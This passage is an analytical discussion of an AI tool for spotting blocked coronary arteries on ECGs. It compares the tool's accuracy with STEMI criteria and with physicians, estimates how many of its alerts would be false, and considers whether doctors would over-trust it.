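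In an earlier validation study that Karim and colleagues cite, the AI detected 66% of blockages with a specificity of 97.7%, while the STEMI criteria detected 33%. Among the 10,000 triage patients imagined above, the AI would find 33 of the 50 blocked arteries instead of 16 or 17. It would also raise about 230 false alarms, so only one alert in eight would be right. Doctors would have to reject the other seven without also rejecting the correct one, and radiologists using older CAD often failed to do this. The actual proportion of correct alerts could be higher or lower, because the program's specificity may differ among ordinary triage patients.

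In the comparison with 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists, the AI's sensitivity and specificity were both 88.9%. REBEL EM reports that the emergency physicians found 59% of the blockages with a specificity of 72%, and the cardiologists found 51% with a specificity of 80%. According to The SGEM, the researchers checked the readings against angiograms (X-ray images of the arteries), blood tests and follow-up. This largely meets McLaren's demand for a standard based on outcomes. However, the physicians had no information about the patients, whose symptoms would normally help them decide.

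The AI misread a heart attack in a patient with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that distorts the ST segment. It also misread an old bulge in the heart wall, which can look like a new attack. It would be most useful to know how doctors respond to the AI on these tracings, but the physicians never saw its answers. *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction* has the same limitation because it also compares a model with clinicians' separate readings.

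Ding and colleagues measured how doctors' answers changed with AI, but they studied cardiomyopathy, and their cardiologists had weeks to reconsider and no patient waiting. A similar study of blocked arteries would need emergency doctors to read tracings with and without the AI, including tracings it gets wrong, and to decide each time whether to call the catheterisation team. False reassurance would be especially important to test. For six of Karim's 42 patients, the AI reported no blockage "with high confidence" on the first tracing. A doctor who knows that the AI finds twice as many blockages as the STEMI criteria may find that message harder to dismiss than an older machine's "normal".
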